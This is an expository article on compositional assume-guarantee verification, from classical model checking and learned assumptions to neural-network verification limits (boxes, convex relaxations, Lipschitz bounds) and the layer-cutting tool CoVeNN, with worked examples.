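# Compositional and assume-guarantee reasoning for neural networks and learned components

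## How assume-guarantee reasoning works and what it needs from a module

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a system with several parts behaves correctly. For each part, an engineer states an assumption about its inputs or surroundings and a guarantee about its outputs that holds whenever the assumption does. The engineer proves each statement separately and checks that the statements fit together, which proves the whole system correct without analysing it all at once. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 1980s for programs whose processes run at the same time. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written instructions, and to aircraft, cars and other machines that contain them.

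Engineers verify systems in parts because verifying a whole system at once can take too much computation. Verification means proving that a property holds in every possible run of a system, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody tried. In model checking, a standard technique for software, a tool explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach and looks for one that violates the property. The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system, a problem known as state explosion. *Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) gives an example using Two Phase Commit, a protocol by which a manager gets a group of machines either all to commit a transaction or all to abort it. With nine machines, the model checker TLC proved the protocol consistent in nearly ten minutes, after generating over 10 million states. With ten machines, it had gone through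 over 48 million states after an hour and had not finished. When Dardik and colleagues split the protocol into four components, the ten-machine proof took 92 seconds and at most 261,002 states.

### The triple and the sequential rule

The basic statement in assume-guarantee reasoning is a triple ⟨A, M, G⟩, where M is a component, A is an assumption about its inputs or surroundings, and G is a guarantee about its outputs. The triple is true if G holds in every system that contains M and satisfies A. If A fails, the triple places no restriction on M. A and G together make up M's contract.

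Suppose that a component M1 passes its output to a component M2. The sequential rule is then:

From ⟨A, M1, I⟩ and ⟨I, M2, G⟩, conclude ⟨A, M2 after M1, G⟩.

The place where the two components meet is a cut, and the interface condition I is a statement about the values that cross it. I is both the guarantee of M1 and the assumption of M2, and finding it is usually the hard part.

For example, suppose a program M1 reads a sensor value x between 0 and 100 and returns y = x/2 + 5. A second program, M2, receives y and returns z = 200/y, which sets the speed of a pump. The speed must stay between 0 and 50. We can choose y ≥ 4 as the interface condition. M1 satisfies it because x ≥ 0, so y ≥ 5. M2 meets its guarantee under this condition because 200/y is positive and at most 50 when y ≥ 4. By the sequential rule, every sensor value in the range leads to a permitted pump speed.

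A usable interface condition has to be weak enough for M1 to satisfy and strong enough for M2 to use. M1 satisfies y ≥ 1, but this condition is too weak for M2 because it allows y = 1, for which z is 200. The condition y ≥ 10 is strong enough for M2, but M1 violates it whenever x is below 10. The conditions that work range from "y is between 5 and 55", which describes M1's outputs exactly, to y ≥ 4, the weakest condition M2 can use. The condition y ≥ 4 leaves out nearly everything about M1, including its formula, so an engineer who rewrites M1 or installs a different sensor need only recheck that y never drops below 4.

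The sequential rule is sound, meaning that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. It is also complete, meaning that whenever the conclusion is true, some I makes both premises true, since I can always be the exact set of values that M1 produces. But completeness doesn't guarantee a useful I, because an interface condition as complicated as M1 saves no work.

Longer chains need one interface condition per cut. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) applies the sequential rule to the layers of a network and aims to make verification effort depend on the sum of the parts rather than their product.

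### Components that run side by side

In many systems, the components run in parallel and exchange messages or share memory, so there is no first or last part. For two such components, whose parallel composition is written M1 ‖ M2, the simplest rule is that ⟨A, M1, G⟩ and ⟨true, M2, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M1 ‖ M2, G⟩, where "true" is an assumption that always holds. Misra and Chandy published one of the earliest rules of this kind in 1981, for processes that send each other messages. Jones followed in 1983 with a rule for programs that share memory. Later authors trace the triple to a 1984 paper by Pnueli. In 1985, Stark gave a rule for concluding that several contracts hold jointly once each holds individually.

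Some parallel rules are circular, meaning that M1's guarantee and M2's guarantee each depend on the other. A careless version of such a rule can prove false conclusions. For example, if x is zero whenever y is zero, and vice versa, it does not follow that either is zero. Adding time makes the argument valid. Suppose that both start at zero, and that each stays zero for one more step as long as the other has been zero so far. Neither can be the first to change, so both remain zero. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) warns that reasoning with circular rules "can be delicate", and Maier showed in 2003 that rules of this kind cannot be both sound and complete. In *Learning to divide and conquer* (2008), Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues avoid this limit by using extra assumptions that appear in the premises but not in the conclusion. In their experiments, however,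 the simple non-circular rule performed better overall.

### What a module has to supply

The pump example is easy because only one number passes between the modules, a designer decided what that number means, and M2 needs only a short condition on it. Assume-guarantee reasoning needs the same things in larger systems, where any of them can be missing.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use a small model of two clients and a server to show how much the number of values crossing a module's boundary matters. Each client requests a shared resource, waits for the server to grant or deny the request, uses the resource and then cancels the reservation. The analysis must prove that the two clients never hold the resource at the same time. An assumption about the server needs eight states if it mentions all eight kinds of action that cross the boundary between the clients and the server, but only three if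 it mentions just the grants and cancellations. If the analysis also ignores the second client's cancellations, it reports a violation that cannot happen, because the first client appears to receive the resource while the second still holds it.

An assumption's meaning depends on which interface actions it keeps. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated that choice with a procedure that starts from the interface actions named in the property and adds others only when a false alarm shows that they are needed. This is a sensible starting point because the property uses the same action names as the interface, such as "grant" and "cancel", which the protocol's designer chose. On a model of a self-service gas station with three customers, the procedure completed the proof with a 25-state assumption, whereas without it the assumption had grown to 473 states when the half-hour time limit ran out.

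A narrow, well-labelled interface does not guarantee that a short sufficient condition exists. If two components exchange a single signal whose correct value depends on a long history of earlier signals, the interface condition has to describe that history. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) concluded that success on large verification problems "depends critically on the construction of suitable abstraction modules", which are simplified stand-ins for the rest of the system.

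### Learning the assumption automatically

For about two decades, people wrote the assumptions by hand, and few outside research groups did so. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) introduced a way to generate them automatically. The method uses the fact that a component and a property together determine a weakest assumption, which allows exactly those surroundings in which the component satisfies the property. In the pump example, M2's weakest assumption is y ≥ 4. For components with finitely many states, the weakest assumption is a finite automaton, a simple machine that accepts some sequences of actions and rejects others. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) can reconstruct an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of query: whether the automaton accepts a given sequence, and whether a guessed automaton is correct.

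Cobleigh and colleagues used a model checker to answer L*'s queries. For a single sequence, the checker tests whether M1 violates G when its environment produces exactly that sequence. For a guessed assumption A, it first checks ⟨A, M1, G⟩. If this fails, A allows too much, and L* uses the counterexample to tighten it. Once ⟨A, M1, G⟩ holds, the checker tests ⟨true, M2, A⟩, and the proof is complete if that holds too. Otherwise, it replays the new counterexample on M1. If M1 violates G, the system has a real fault. If not, A was stricter than necessary, and L* loosens it.

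In one of their examples, an Input component accepts an item, sends it to an Output component and waits for an acknowledgement. The property is that inputs and outputs alternate. The first assumption that L* produced about Output had one state and allowed an acknowledgement immediately after a send, so Input could accept a second item before the first was output. The second assumption excluded this behaviour and was sufficient. The procedure always terminates. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* produces at most n − 1 incorrect assumptions, each larger than the last.

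Early experiments showed mixed savings. On part of the control software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover, the learning procedure found that the property did not hold. It never explored more than 464 states in a single check, compared with 3,630 for the two components together, but its repeated guessing meant it took 8.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 for checking the components together. Later experiments by Păsăreanu and colleagues were also mixed. On a model of flight software for the Mars Exploration Rovers, with six users competing for shared resources, whole-system checking ran out of memory, while the learned proof finished in 92 seconds and used 47 megabytes. On the gas station with five customers, the learned proof used 5.3 megabytes and took 47 seconds, while whole-system checking used 6.3 megabytes and took 0.8 seconds.

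In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tested whether decomposition generally gives an advantage over verifying the whole system. A system with several processes can be split into two groups in many ways, and a bad result might only reflect a bad split, so they tried every two-way split for a set of systems and properties, using two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. They then added more copies of the repeated tasks to see whether any split made it possible to verify a system that was too large to verify whole. Only a few did, and only for systems a few sizes larger. They call the results "discouraging". In their earlier conference version, they went further and wrote that the result "raises doubts about the usefulness" of the method.

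Păsăreanu and colleagues give a more positive account of the conference study. It covered four properties of the gas station and nine of Chiron, a system for building user interfaces, and for most of these the learned proof did better than whole-system checking, with an assumption of one state. The two accounts are compatible, since a split can save memory on a small system without extending the range of systems that anyone can verify. The study considered only splits into two groups, with assumptions that an algorithm generated, and an engineer who knows a system well may find better ones. Still, the conditions were favourable in one respect, because the systems were ordinary software that people had already divided into processes with named actions.

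As recently as 2024, Dardik and colleagues wrote that research into automatic decomposition had had limited success, and that verifying a system's components can take more work than verifying the system directly. They propose splitting a specification into small pieces, then regrouping these into new components that are easier to verify.

### Neural networks and verification queries

A neural network comes with far less structure of this kind. It consists of layers, and each layer is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. In a ReLU network, the type that most verification research deals with, a neuron takes the values u₁, …, uₙ of the layer before it and computes

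v = max(0, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + b).

The neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant b and replaces a negative result with zero. Neurons in the output layer usually skip the last step. Training sets the weights and constants. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and nobody decides in advance what their values stand for.

A verification query for a network N is the question of whether every input in a region A produces an output that satisfies a condition G, so it can be written as the triple ⟨A, N, G⟩. A common example is local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for all small changes to one given input. For instance, no slight alteration of a particular photograph of a stop sign changes the answer to "speed limit". To settle a query, a verifier can combine the network's equations, the input region and the negation of the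 output condition into one formula and search for values that satisfy it. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and their sum y as its output. We want to check whether y ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1. When x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x. When x < 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds. With n neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of zero and positive outputs, so checking each case soon becomes impractical as n grows.

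Verifiers save computation by over-approximation, which means calculating with a set that contains every value that can occur and usually some that cannot. The simplest such set is a box, which gives each neuron its own lower and upper bound. Both hidden neurons in the example lie between 0 and 1, so the box implies y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but does not settle whether y ≤ 1, so a verifier using only the box would have to return "unknown".

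A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it proves every true one. Checking all the cases is sound and complete. The box is sound but incomplete, and an "unknown" result from it is not evidence that the property is false. Practical tools mix the two approaches, but deep networks are still an obstacle. According to *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, the deepest networks in the field's verification competition had grown from 6 layers to 21 by 2025, still too few to reflect the complexity of modern models.

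### Inside the network or around it

Engineers can place a contract inside a network or around it. Inside, the natural place to divide the network is between two layers. The sequential rule then applies unchanged, with the early layers as M1, the later layers as M2 and a condition on hidden values as I, and tools now exist that generate such conditions automatically. But this division lacks most of what made ordinary interfaces workable. A hidden layer may pass on thousands of values whose meaning no designer chose. The property to be proved concerns the network's outputs and does not refer to these values, so engineers have no shared vocabulary to start from.

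With a contract around the network, the whole network is one component of a larger system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, take this approach for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. In this closed loop, a network estimates the aircraft's state from the images, a controller turns the estimates into steering commands, and the aircraft's motion changes the next image. They group the controller and the physical motion as M1, and the camera and the network as M2. Only the aircraft's actual state and the network's estimate of it cross the boundary between M1 and M2, and engineers know what both mean.

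For M1, the approach works much as it did for the Mars rovers. An algorithm computes the weakest assumption A on the estimates under which the aircraft stays on the taxiway, so ⟨A, M1, G⟩ holds by construction. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues consider the other premise, ⟨true, M2, A⟩, infeasible to check formally, because the network is too complex and nobody can write a precise mathematical model of the camera and everything that affects its images, such as changing light. They propose instead to use A as a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm during operation if the network's estimates violate the assumption. Other researchers write the contract as a bound on the estimate's error, but they too need evidence that the real camera and network stay within it.

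## Why a hidden layer makes a poor interface

If the property is true of a neural network, the exact set of values that the first part can produce always works as an interface condition, as it does in any other system. But that set is hard to describe and compute with, and it is hard to find a simpler condition that still suffices.

### The exact condition

Suppose the permitted inputs form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents, such as a square or a cube. The weighted sums in a layer stretch, turn or flatten this region into another convex polytope. The ReLU step then replaces negative values with zero, which can fold the region. The result is a union of convex polytopes, and later layers can fold each of these again (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*).

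The earlier example with hidden neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x) contains one such fold. For x between −1 and 1, at least one neuron is zero and the other lies between 0 and 1, so the possible pairs of values form two line segments that meet at a right angle. If a network has d inputs, each with its own such pair of neurons, the reachable set has 2ᵈ convex pieces, one for each choice of which neuron in each pair is zero, and fewer convex pieces cannot cover it exactly. With 20 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, there are over a million pieces.

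The pieces sometimes fit together into a simpler set. Mao and colleagues describe a network that computes the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1. Its neurons have 2ᵈ⁻¹ combinations of zero and positive outputs, but the pieces form a single convex polytope at every layer. Even the million-piece set can be described briefly by saying that at least one neuron in every pair is zero. But writing that description requires knowing the formula behind the neurons, and a verifier that uses it may still have to work through the combinations one by one.

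The exact set also describes only what the early layers do, whereas the condition y ≥ 4 in the pump example came from what the second program needed. No designer decided what the later layers of a network need from the earlier ones, because training adjusts both at once. The later layers do have a weakest assumption, but it has to be computed from the weights, and for a ReLU network the set of hidden values it allows can also be a union of very many polytopes.

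### Rescaling a neuron

The numbers in a hidden layer don't have a fixed scale. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, its output changes from v to cv, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any z. If we then divide its outgoing weights by c, a weight a becomes a/c, and the neuron's contribution to the next layer is still (a/c) · cv = a · v. The network computes the same function, but the condition "output ≤ 1" on this neuron has to be rewritten as "output ≤ c".

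In the two-neuron network whose output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), we can multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100. The neuron then computes max(0, 100x), and the network's output stays the same for every x. Before the change, both hidden values were at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. Afterwards, the first hidden value exceeds 1 whenever x is above 0.01.

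Rescaling each hidden neuron separately in this way, or reordering the neurons within a layer, leaves the output unchanged. The first kind of change is called a rescaling symmetry. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) found that earlier bounds on how far a network's output moves when its weights change did not account for these symmetries, and they proved a bound that stays the same under rescaling.

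Ordinary interfaces can change units too, for example from litres to gallons, but their documentation records the unit. A hidden layer has no such documentation. A condition on hidden values can still support a proof about one fixed network, since whoever rescales the neurons can rescale the condition to match, but it can't serve as a lasting specification. If an engineer retrains the early and later layers together, the new network may behave just as well and still violate every hidden-layer condition written for the old one.

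### Boxes

Instead of the exact set, verifiers use a family of simpler conditions. Boxes require the least computation, but *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that they lose precision that no choice of network can fully restore.

Their main result needs only three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. A network classifies a point by the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the most we can ask is that the sign stays correct at every distance below 1 from each point. A network with one hidden layer can do this. For example, 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals 1 − |x|, is positive when |x| < 1 and negative when |x| > 1.

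In the example, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and r for inputs within a distance r of zero, so box analysis gives 1 − 2r as a lower bound on the output. The true minimum is 1 − r. Box analysis therefore proves that the sign is positive only when r is below 1/2, although the network is correct for every r below 1. Mirman and colleagues illustrate this loss of precision with another network, which is robust. Box analysis returns an output range of −1 to 1 for each of the input intervals from −3 to −1, from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 3, which leaves all three signs undecided.

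Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network, of any depth or shape, allows box analysis to confirm the correct sign around all three points for every distance below 1. Suppose such a network existed. Its output would be positive strictly between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. The paper's central theorem, which concerns inputs that share an output, then implies that box analysis computes an output range that includes 0 for some interval strictly between −1 and 1. Box analysis therefore fails to show that the output is positive on that interval, which contradicts the supposition.

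This result depends on the words "every distance below 1". Mao and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function made of flat pieces and any margin of error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has box bounds accurate to within that margin. So for any single distance below 1, such as 0.99, a suitable network exists, though it may need to be large.

Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. Mirman and colleagues place points at successive even numbers, with alternating labels, and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any α between 0 and 1, once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), no such network has signs that box analysis can confirm within a distance α of every point. For α = 0.1, 25 points are enough, even though neighbouring points are twenty times that distance apart. This happens because each neuron bends the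 function once and then keeps adding its slope all the way to one end of the line. Positive and negative slopes cancel in the actual function, but box analysis adds up their sizes, so the error grows towards the ends.

Mirman and colleagues propose that these theorems explain the gap in practice between ordinary accuracy and provably robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best networks at the time classified over 95% of test images correctly, but the best provably robust accuracy was about 60%. The theorems are consistent with this gap but don't explain its size, because they concern points on a line and, in the three-point case, require provability right up to the boundary.

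### Convex sets

A box leaves out every relation between neurons. In the network for 1 − |x|, adding the condition that the two hidden values sum to at most r restores the exact lower bound of 1 − r. Such linear inequalities describe convex sets, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. Most verifiers that improve on boxes use convex sets because computers can optimise over them efficiently.

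Common convex relaxations treat one neuron at a time, with inequalities that link its output to its input. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that even the most precise single-neuron relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes certain simple functions of several inputs, such as the larger of two numbers. If a network computes this maximum as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Inequalities that cover several neurons jointly can remove this error.

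Mao and colleagues asked what happens at the far end of this progression, when a verifier may use any convex set at all. They give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first part of the network computes two hidden values:

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The second part returns |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which four more ReLU neurons can compute. The property to prove is that the output is always at least 1.

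When u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1 because x₁ is at least −1. When either is zero, the other can be as large as 2. The reachable set U therefore consists of the triangle where u₁ and u₂ are non-negative and sum to at most 1, plus two arms along the axes, from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2). In the triangle, the output is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On each arm, the value that is zero alone contributes 1 to the output. The minimum output is therefore 1, and the property is true.

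No convex interface condition at this cut can prove it. The input (−1, −1) produces the hidden values (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). Any condition that the first part satisfies must allow both points, and a convex one must also allow their midpoint, (1, 1), which the network never produces. At (1, 1), the second part returns 0. Even the convex hull of U, the smallest convex set containing it, therefore gives a lower bound of 0 instead of 1.

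A general lemma covers every network split into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂, with a convex polytope X of permitted inputs. Consider a verifier that goes through the network layer by layer and always finds the tightest convex set relating a layer's inputs to its outputs. No convex method that works one layer at a time can be more precise. Writing conv for the convex hull, Mao and colleagues proved that

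computed lower bound ≤ min f₂(conv f₁(X)), and

computed upper bound ≥ max f₂(conv f₁(X)).

This ideal verifier never does better than replacing the reachable hidden values at any cut with their convex hull and then bounding the second part of the network on that hull.

The lemma leads to a theorem that the error can be arbitrarily large. For any input region with more than one point and any number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least T above the lower bound that the ideal verifier computes, and another has a true maximum at least T below the computed upper bound. The construction uses one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden values, u₁ = max(0, x + 1) and u₂ = max(0, x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The convex hull of this path also contains the straight segment from (0, 0) to (2, 1), which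 passes through (1, 0.5). The second part of the network returns 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|, which is zero at (1, 0.5) and at least T everywhere on the actual path.

Scaling up the output weights enlarges both this error and the network's true range, so Mao and colleagues proved separately that the ratio of the computed range to the true range can also grow without limit. They also considered verifiers that process many consecutive layers jointly. Even if a verifier can handle 99% of the layers at once, or any other fixed fraction short of all of them, for any given threshold there is a network on which its error exceeds that threshold. They construct such a network by inserting layers between f₁ and f₂ that pass their values on unchanged, until no group of jointly processed layers reaches from f₁ to f₂. Only a verifier that processes the whole network at once avoids this limit, which they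 call the "universal convex barrier" and extend to other common types of neuron. They formalised all their proofs in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

### Norm bounds

Verifiers can also bound how far hidden values move without bounding the values themselves. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance δ never moves the output by more than Lδ. This constant gives a robustness guarantee. If a classifier has Lipschitz constant L and its score for the chosen answer exceeds every other score by at least m, no change to the input smaller than m/(√2 · L) can alter the answer.

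Contracts of this kind chain easily. If the first part of a network multiplies distances by at most L₁ and the second part by at most L₂, the whole network multiplies them by at most L₁L₂. The interface condition is that the hidden values move by at most L₁δ. For the weighted sums in one layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases distances. From these facts, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives a standard bound for the whole network, the product of the layers' spectral norms.

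This product can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, a network that returns max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the product for its two layers is also 1 when both weight matrices are the identity. Multiplying the first neuron's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10, while doing the reverse for the second neuron, leaves the function unchanged. But each matrix now has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. It is too large because the first matrix stretches changes in x₁ most and the second stretches changes in x₂ most, whereas multiplying the norms treats both matrices as stretching the same direction most. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* likewise warns that combining layer-wise norms can give loose results.

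The warning in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) concerns power iteration, a fast method that estimates each layer's norm separately. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is not a practical alternative. Scaman and Virmaux proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

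A better interface condition keeps track of direction. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, compute a matrix Mᵢ for the cut after each layer i. If the input moves by a distance δ and the hidden values at that cut change by a vector Δ, their construction ensures that

Δᵀ Mᵢ Δ ≤ δ².

This confines Δ to an ellipsoid, which can be long in some directions and short in others, whereas a norm bound confines it to a ball. Each matrix follows from the one before:

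Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ.

Here M₀ is the identity matrix, and Wᵢ holds the layer's weights. The algorithm chooses each diagonal matrix Λᵢ to keep the final bound small. An older method, LipSDP, chooses all the Λᵢ together by solving one large matrix condition for the whole network. Xu and Sivaranjani proved that the large condition holds exactly when all the small ones do, so the split itself loses no precision. Their algorithm can still lose some because it chooses the Λᵢ one at a time.

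In their experiments, that loss was tiny. On a random network with 20 layers of 80 neurons, the layer-by-layer bound was 0.7652 times the product of spectral norms, compared with 0.7648 for LipSDP. The layer-by-layer method took 28 seconds, and LipSDP took 303. With 30 layers, LipSDP exceeded the 15-minute limit. With 100 layers, the layer-by-layer method finished in 157 seconds and gave a bound of 0.557 times the product.

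The improvement here is less than a factor of two, but the factor depends heavily on the network. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested the same method on random networks generated differently in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. For one with 20 layers of 40 neurons, the product was 5,187 and the layer-by-layer bound was 10.6. They also introduced a version that uses the input region. Within a small region, many ReLU neurons are always positive or always zero, so the algorithm can treat them as linear functions. For inputs within a distance of 1 of a chosen point, this version lowered the bound for the same network to 0.17.

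On a random 30-layer network, the product of the layers' norms was about 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the network's actual sensitivity at the centre of the input region was 0.0015. The certified bounds approached 0.0015 as the region shrank. The gain was smaller on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, which had only three hidden layers and therefore fewer norms to multiply. On that network, the local method could guarantee an unchanged answer within an average distance 6.14 times the distance that the product allowed.

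### Recovering exact bounds

The impossibility results apply to particular families of interface conditions, and the sequential rule itself remains complete. In Mao and colleagues' two-input example, the condition "u₁ = 0, or u₂ = 0, or u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1" works. The first part of the network always satisfies it, and the second part returns at least 1 in each of the three cases. This proves the property at the same cut where every convex condition fails, because convex conditions cannot express the "or".

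The theorems also show only that bad networks exist for each method, not that a typical trained network is bad or that a particular proof needs exact bounds. For example, a box is enough to prove that 1 − |x| stays positive when x is within 0.4 of zero, although it can't prove this for x within 0.6. Researchers can test how much precision real networks require by using algorithms that choose the conditions automatically.

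Verifiers can get the effect of "or" by dividing the input region and verifying each piece separately. Mao and colleagues proved that the ideal layer-by-layer convex verifier gives exact bounds if every piece is a convex polytope and remains one after every layer. The smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound over all the pieces are then exact for the whole region. Branch and bound, the leading complete approach, similarly picks a neuron that can be either zero or positive, splits the problem into those two cases, and repeats until the bounds for each case are tight enough.

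The number of cases can grow exponentially, though better conditions can reduce it. For the network that computes the largest of d numbers, branch and bound with one-neuron conditions needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases to reach exact bounds. The ideal convex verifier needs only one, because the input region stays convex throughout. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, this verifier never needs more cases than one-neuron methods.

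Rewriting the network is another way to make convex conditions exact. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of the output y. Mao and colleagues add a few ReLU neurons at the end that compute

m + max(0, y − m) − max(0, y − n).

This expression leaves outputs between m and n unchanged and clips the rest to that range. The difference between its two max terms always lies between 0 and n − m. This bound is linear, so it still holds when the verifier takes the convex hull, and the verifier obtains the exact range. In the two-input example, m is 1 and n is 2, so the false output of 0 at the point (1, 1) becomes 1.

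Using this construction to verify an existing network is circular, because building the clip requires the bounds that the verifier was supposed to find. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is impractical. An engineer who deploys the clipped network gets a guarantee, but it comes from the clip and would hold whatever the hidden layers did.

Every continuous piecewise-linear function has at least one ReLU network for which layer-by-layer convex conditions give exact bounds, so the imprecision comes from how a network computes a function rather than from the function itself. Training could therefore favour networks whose hidden layers are easier to describe. Existing methods for training verifiable networks rely on one-neuron conditions. Mao and colleagues suggest that joint conditions may work better, but they leave practical algorithms to future work.

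## Cutting a network at its layers with machine-generated conditions

Most current verifiers already work through a network one layer at a time. αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two of the strongest tools in the field's 2024 competition, use bound propagation. For each neuron, the verifier finds two linear functions of the previous layer, one a lower bound on the neuron's value and the other an upper bound. Substituting these functions into one another gives bounds on the network's output in terms of its input. If those bounds are too loose, the verifier turns to branch and bound. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) credits the combination of bound propagation and branch and bound with a key role in settling many difficult properties.

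To cut a network in the assume-guarantee sense, the verifier summarizes the values that cross the cut, discards everything else it computed about the earlier layers, and analyzes the later layers using only the summary. Bound propagation alone doesn't do this, because the verifier keeps the relations between layers until it reaches the output.

A small example shows how cutting a network can lose precision. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the hidden values are u₁ = max(0, x + 2) and u₂ = max(0, x + 1), and the output is y = u₁ − u₂. Neither sum is ever negative, so u₁ = x + 2 and u₂ = x + 1, and a verifier that keeps these relations finds that y is always 1. If we cut after the hidden layer and keep only a box, we know that u₁ lies between 1 and 3 and u₂ between 0 and 2. These bounds show only that y lies between −1 and 3, so we can no longer prove even that y ≥ 0.

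Cutting a network reduces the memory needed to verify it. Verifiers run on graphics cards, which have little memory compared with the rest of the computer, and a verifier that runs out of memory stops without an answer. Branch and bound makes the problem worse because, in the worst case, each layer produces several cases, and all the later layers must be analysed separately for each one. A cut merges these cases into one summary. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Duong, Shriver, Nguyen and Dwyer, presents CoVeNN, a tool that uses such cuts to save memory. It divides the network, generates the interface conditions and relies on an existing verifier to check each piece.

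### Choosing the cuts

CoVeNN can cut a loop-free network anywhere that separates it into an earlier and a later part. Ideally, cuts should fall at the inputs of layers, because existing verifiers handle the resulting pieces well. They should also carry as few values as possible, to keep the interface condition small. Later cuts are better because they make the computed condition more precise. Each piece should be as large as the verifier can manage, so that there are fewer cuts and less information is lost.

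The preference for cuts that carry few values matters most in networks whose layers don't form a simple chain. A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks in which the data follows two paths that rejoin at the end. A cut inside a block has to carry values from both paths, whereas a cut between blocks carries only the joined result. An autoencoder compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them, so the compressed layer is an even more obvious place to cut.

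These preferences are based on size and convenience, not on whether a layer's values mean something or whether the later layers need only a simple condition.

### Guessing a box and correcting it

After choosing the cuts, CoVeNN uses the verifier to compute a box around the first piece's outputs, takes that box as the input region of the next piece, and repeats this to the end of the network. If the last box is tight enough to prove the output property, the proof is complete. Usually it isn't, so CoVeNN refines the boxes.

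Refinement starts with a search for inputs that push the hidden values at a cut as low and as high as possible. The search follows the network's gradients, as training does, and gives a second box, spanning the extremes it found. This sampled box is usually too small to be a valid interface condition, because the search may have missed more extreme values. The coarse box is valid but too large. CoVeNN therefore guesses bounds between the two:

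guessed lower bound = sampled lower bound − F · (sampled lower bound − coarse lower bound)

and likewise for the upper bound. F is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the sampled box and 1 the coarse one. To save time, CoVeNN makes guesses only for a fixed number of neurons, those with the widest ranges.

The verifier then checks each guess, and a failed check still gives a usable bound. Suppose the guess is that a hidden value n is at least −3. The verifier computes a lower bound on n + 3. A result of 0 or more proves the guess. A result of −1 proves only that n ≥ −4, so CoVeNN uses that bound instead. This weaker bound can still be tighter than the coarse box, because the verifier works on a few specific inequalities instead of bounding every neuron in one quick pass.

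Duong and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The property to verify is y₁ > y₂. CoVeNN cuts the network into N₁ and N₂, and N₁ passes two hidden values, n₁ and n₂, to N₂.

| Box | Range of n₁ | Range of n₂ | Does N₁ stay inside it? | Is it enough for N₂? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Yes | No |
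| Sampled | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | No | Yes |
| Guessed | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | Not proved | Yes |
| Corrected | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Yes | Yes |

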